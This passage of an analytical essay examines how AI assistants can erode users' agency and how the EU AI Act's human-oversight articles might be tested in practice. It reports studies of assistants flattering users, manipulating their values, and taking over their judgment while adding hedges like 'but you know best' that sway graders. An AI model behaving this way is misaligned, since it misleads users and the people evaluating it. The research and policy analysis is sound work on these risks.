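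A transcript doesn't show what the user valued beforehand, so even a careful reader may be unable to tell whether a judgment was the user's own. It also contains only the user's side of a quarrel, so if Claude calls a partner abusive, that could be a distortion or the first accurate description the user has heard. A message Claude scripted for the user may say exactly what the user meant but couldn't put into words.

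The log of a conversation also usually ends before its effects appear. Sharma and colleagues found signs of an actual distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of the December conversations and of an actual distorted action in 0.018 per cent, or about 720 and 270 conversations. They found no actual distortion of value judgments in that sample. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people may regret a decision without telling Claude, or never realise that it wasn't really their own. But errors could also make the figures too high, because a user who says "you've opened my eyes" may have learned something true, and the model may sometimes classify role play as belief.

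Logs also don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, so they can't establish whether using it left the person worse off. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner might otherwise have reflected alone for a week, or asked a friend who gives worse advice.

Experiments can test how talking to a chatbot affects people. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues on real interpersonal conflicts, in which talking to a flattering AI made participants less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, whose title summarises the result: *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. A trial designed to measure agency would record people's values and plans, then give an assistant to a randomly chosen group, and ask everyone months later what they had done and whether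 they still endorsed it.

### Delegation as a choice

Handing over a judgment can itself be an exercise of agency, because nobody can deliberate over everything and deciding what not to think about is part of running one's life. People have always left some decisions to accountants, doctors and friends whose taste they trust. A father who has a chatbot plan the week's meals and answer the school's emails may gain an hour each evening with his children. If he has thought about which of these things matters to him, he is acting on his own aims more than a father who insists on doing it all himself.

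Both main papers accept much of this. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Sharma and colleagues hold that neither deferring nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. Their example is a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think a lost skill matters if the person needs it to see the world accurately, know their own values or act on them.

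Some evidence suggests that people usually stay in charge. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab designed its own study of Claude conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic (2026) published early results. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it produced. But in over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo, most often when they wanted professional guidance in areas such as law or finance.

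Claude itself sorted these conversations by answering the researchers' questions about each one, and nobody could read the originals to check for misleading categories. The fact that users set the direction is also better evidence of control than of agency, because a user who asks for a break-up message and then changes two words may have let Claude decide how to treat the other person.

### A test for surrender

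Whether someone copies a chatbot's answer word for word isn't enough to tell us if they have handed over their judgment. Suppose the same father asks for a message to his brother, whom he hasn't spoken to for a year. He might send the draft unchanged because it matches what he wanted to say, or because he has stopped asking himself what he wants to say.

Researchers could test whether people have delegated only the wording of a message or have also surrendered the judgment behind it. Before opening the chatbot, participants would write down what they wanted from the message and which parts they were leaving to the assistant. Some would then receive a draft that fitted their aims and others a draft that conflicted with them, such as a message full of blame when the person had written that he wanted to make peace. People who had delegated only the wording should notice the conflict and change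 the draft. People who had surrendered the judgment would accept both kinds of draft about equally often, or decide after reading the conflicting one that it was what they had wanted all along.

The test should include decisions of varying importance, because people who delegate by choice should check more carefully when more is at stake. Some of the delegation Shaw and Nave observed was probably a choice, since their participants had little reason to care about the puzzles and became more selective when offered money and given feedback. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they consulted, so indifference can't fully explain their behavior.

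Many users couldn't recognise a bad answer to a question about a lease or a drug, however carefully they checked it. They can still delegate sensibly if they use evidence about the assistant to decide when to rely on it. Someone who learns that it often gets leases wrong should take the next one to a lawyer.

A follow-up some weeks later would show people the aims they wrote down beside the draft they accepted, and ask whether they would hand over the same decision again. Asking whether they were satisfied would not be enough, because users favorably rated conversations that seemed to have left them with false beliefs. They would also need to know the likely downsides, including the lower persistence Liu and colleagues found in some experiments after people had used AI.

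Writing down their aims forces people to pause, so participants in the test would probably surrender less than they do at home. For ethical reasons, the conflicting drafts would also have to be about invented situations or stay inside the laboratory. Nobody seems to have run such a test on personal decisions.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules on dependence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't good for them. Anthropic also wants Claude to support people's independent thinking and, when someone relies on it for emotional support, to show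 that it cares about the person having other support. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

Anthropic's standard is close to the test above, but an assistant has to apply it with much less information, often guessing from one conversation what the person would endorse. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and can miss patterns that build up over time. A hundred requests for help wording a text message may each be harmless, but together they could mean that someone no longer writes to their partner without help.

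There is little evidence that models follow such rules, and most of it is old. Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) built HumanAgencyBench, which uses simulated requests to test, for instance, whether an assistant encourages learning and leaves important decisions to the user. They found low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but were the worst at avoiding manipulating users' values. In the December conversations, Claude sometimes did what the constitution now discourages, but those conversations took place before Anthropic published it, so they can't show whether it has changed Claude's behavior.

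Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Such models score possible answers during training, and the assistant learns to give answers that score well. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgment, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer to each prompt. The picked answers took over the user's judgment about as often as answers picked without the model, so training with it would do little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

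The same experiment shows how an assistant could seem to follow the rules without changing much. The AI that graded the answers sometimes rated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A user who wants to be told what to do can easily ignore that phrase. A better measure would be what users do next, such as whether they state a view of their own or change the draft.

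AI developers and researchers have paid little attention to dependence compared with other risks. Chalkidis and Søgaard (*Brainrot*, 2026) searched for keywords in the technical documents of seven families of AI models from 2022 to 2025, and found that deskilling and addiction were far less prominent than topics such as toxic content or cybersecurity. Among about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, they found 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none on deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, such as "overreliance" or "agency", so the true number is probably higher.

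Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that such harms are harder to identify than a violent image or a false statement, and that companies have no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use their products less. The thumbs-up data support this. A developer that trains its assistant to win immediate approval has a reason to let it keep supplying verdicts and scripts. A developer that follows the constitution's standard would sometimes have to let the assistant ask users what they think first, and accept lower ratings from people who only wanted an answer.

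## The European requirement for human oversight

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules on dependence and can change them. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. This requirement does not apply yet, and it is unclear how an employer would prove that its overseers can do what the law requires.

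Most writing assistants, coding agents and everyday chats fall outside the requirement, because whether it applies depends on what a system is for. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it in their work. Article 14 mainly concerns providers. Its first paragraph requires them to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The second gives the purpose, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy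 and setting. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table shows the human abilities each requirement seems to need, and separates what a provider can design from what only an employer can supply.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Capacity | Provider can design | Depends on the employer |
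|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for malfunctions | Knowledge, attention | A list of known failures, alerts | Training, and how much each person has to watch |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Knowledge, attention | Reminders, several options instead of one answer | Workload and targets |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowledge, task skill | Clear scores, evidence beside each output | Choosing people who know the work |
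| 4(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Task skill, time, authority | An override that takes seconds | Time to check, and no penalty for disagreeing |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | Time, authority | A stop control that works | Permission to use it, and a way to carry on without the system |

The word "limitations" in clause 4(a) points to knowledge of failures, which a provider could supply by listing the cases its system gets wrong.

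Clause 4(b) defines automation bias as automatically relying or over-relying on a system's output, which is broader than the usual research definition and seems to cover complacency too. The clause requires only that overseers can remain aware of this tendency, not that they resist it. The AI-trained physicians had taken a course on critical evaluation and still did worse when the advice they received contained planted errors. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier also see difficulties in enforcing a duty to be aware.

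Clause 4(c) is stricter, because it concerns whether the interpretation is correct. An explanation may not be enough to ensure that it is. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

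Clauses 4(d) and 4(e) concern power over the system. Stopping a hiring tool is technically easy, but somebody then has to sort the applications by hand. If the recruiters have forgotten how, or never learned, they will find it hard to stop the tool in practice.

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

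### Competent overseers and AI literacy

Article 26 requires an employer that deploys an AI system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The employer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act.

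The article leaves employers free to organise their own staff and resources. It doesn't limit how many cases one person may review in an hour, or explicitly require overseers to keep up their ability to do the work unaided. "Competence" and "support" could cover both, but an employer could also take them to mean only a training course and a helpline. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. The last column of the table supports this, since workload and the freedom to disagree are largely outside the provider's control.

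Article 4, on AI literacy, is wider, because it covers the staff of every provider and deployer of an AI system, high-risk or not. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, replaced the article with a weaker version. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development" of it, but do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls this an obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model. The lawmakers said they changed the duty because it was a burden, particularly for smaller firms.

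The change does not lower the standard for overseers of high-risk systems, because the Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 as they were. It matters more to someone like the press officer, whose hospital must now offer some support but need not ensure that anyone can spot a false figure. The practical loss may be small if employers would have bought only general training. But the new wording no longer sets a level that somebody could in principle test.

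### When the duties begin

Article 4 has applied since February 2025, and its new wording since the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, start later than planned:

- Systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, have until 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

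The lawmakers blamed the delay partly on technical standards that were not ready. The high-risk duties will apply to a hiring tool put on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore use an unchanged tool for years without any duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

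### Green's objection

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that people can't provide the oversight that policies of this kind require, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green also thinks that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency that might otherwise have had to drop an unreliable algorithm can keep it by promising that an official will check the results.

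He would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, illustrates the second worry. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed that oncologists would catch unsafe recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them.

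The Act guards against some of this. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system meets other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data, so a provider cannot offer a human reviewer in place of an accurate system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so a company cannot escape the rules by adding a reviewer. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires evidence that the overseers catch errors, which is what Green wants most.

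### Oversight that works under conditions

Sterz and colleagues offer a more hopeful view. They set out four conditions for effective oversight, including causal power and fitting intentions. If oversight works whenever all four hold, a failure means that at least one was missing, and an organisation may be able to supply it. The EDPS builds on these conditions and describes several failures that are consistent with one of them being missing.

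From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, staff had the formal power to review each notice, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many notices went out without a proper check.

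The EDPS wants organisations to give overseers enough time, training and usable controls, and to make sure they have nothing to fear from overriding a system. It accepts much of Green's criticism, and warns that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes and that oversight cannot make up for a defective system.

Allegheny County's screeners often departed from wrong scores, which is evidence against the claim that people cannot provide this oversight. The Polish and Australian cases show what was missing when oversight failed, but they do not show that supplying it would have been enough. The right intentions may be the hardest condition to supply. The EDPS cites an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some had help from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from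 one that was not. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Even if an employer trains its overseers to resist the software, it may have taught them to want the same unfair result.

Green and his critics may disagree mainly about what to assume when nobody has checked whether oversight works, and less about whether it ever can. If oversight works only under conditions that vary between workplaces, an employer needs evidence that its own workplace meets them. This supports requiring employers to prove that oversight works, even if Green is too pessimistic about people. His proposal for public review fits a government agency better than a private company. But Article 26 already requires employers to tell workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and those representatives could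 ask to see the evidence.

### A hiring tool on paper

Suppose a logistics company buys a tool that reads CVs and recommends whether to interview each applicant. Two recruiters oversee it. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, lists recruitment among the uses to which the December 2027 date applies. (If the company built its own CV-sifting agent instead, it would probably count as a provider, going by Data Protection Report's list, and take on those duties as well.)

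The company could put together a convincing and accurate file as proof of human oversight even if its two recruiters accepted 400 recommendations on a Monday morning without opening a CV. The file would contain the recruiters' names, their certificates from a half-day course, a slide on automation bias, the manual, pictures of the override and stop buttons, six months of logs, and copies of the notices to applicants and workers' representatives. Some companies seem to have less than this. IAPP reports that teams asked for proof of oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

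More detailed questions help to a degree. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring case and found that two designated overseers could each leave responsibility to the other. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes asking, for example, whether overseers can correct a misread CV or adjust a ranking, and whether their disagreements feed into later versions of the system. A company could answer these questions accurately and still not know how many errors its recruiters miss.

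### The same tool with planted errors

To find out, the company could use 100 old applications with the names changed. Experienced recruiters who have not seen the tool's output would first judge applications against written criteria, and the company would include only those on which the recruiters agree. It would then attach a wrong recommendation to 50 and a right one to the other 50. The errors should resemble ones the tool makes, such as ignoring a foreign qualification or favouring a CV that copies phrases from the job advert.

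The company would mix these into 2,400 real applications over several months, so that planted errors make up only 2 per cent of what the overseers see. The overseers should know that they are being tested but not which applications are tests. They would also judge 50 similar applications without the tool, to show whether they have the skill. The results in this table are invented.

| Right without the tool | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Likely explanation |
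|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 3 of 50 | Oversight works for this kind of error |
| 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 2 of 50 | The recruiters have the skill, but the tool or the pace of work stops them from using it |
| 24 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 4 of 50 | They lack the skill or the information to judge |

For the failure in the second row, the company might cut the workload or have recruiters decide before they see the recommendation. Neither would help much with the failure in the third row, where the recruiters would need training in the job they are hiring for, or different people would have to do the review. The company could also let recruiters record doubts privately. If they doubted 40 of the wrong recommendations but overrode only 15, the problem would be their authority to override recommendations rather than their skill at spotting wrong ones.

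A test with fifty errors gives only a rough estimate of the share recruiters catch. If they catch 43, their true rate could be anywhere from about 73 to 94 per cent. If they catch 9 in a test with only ten errors, it could be as low as 55 per cent. The company would also have to decide in advance what result is good enough, because the Act sets no pass mark.

Such a test would miss some kinds of discrimination. A recruiter who sees one application at a time can't tell that the tool rejects older applicants more often. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which somebody looks at patterns over days or weeks. To test systemic oversight, the company could lower the scores of everyone with a career break in a copy of one month's results and see whether whoever reviews the monthly figures notices. It would first have to choose a definition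 of fairness, since the common definitions cannot all hold at once. Given the Joint Research Centre's result, some of the planted errors should also be unfair in a way that suits the company.

### What the guidance asks for

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes this kind of test. Overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions correctly. The paper also discusses using a checklist instead, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about overtrust. It suggests combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist leaves doubt.

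Their main concern about tests is the cost. Someone with training in psychology or human-computer interaction has to design the study, the result may not apply in another workplace, and an employer may have to repeat the study after a software update or a change of staff. Small firms would find this hardest. The burden might be smaller if the provider tested the tool with several customers and each employer ran a shorter check of its own.

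Official guidance on the oversight duties is still developing. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and guidelines on the requirements are to follow. The Omnibus requires these to cover Article 26 as well as Article 14, so they could set out what evidence of competence an employer needs. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. European and international standards bodies were also drafting relevant standards in 2025, according to Langer and colleagues.

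Organisations using the template from Gaube and colleagues describe the measurable results of their oversight, such as lower error rates. They can do this only if they count errors, so the template comes close to requiring a test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it had done as the best option available.
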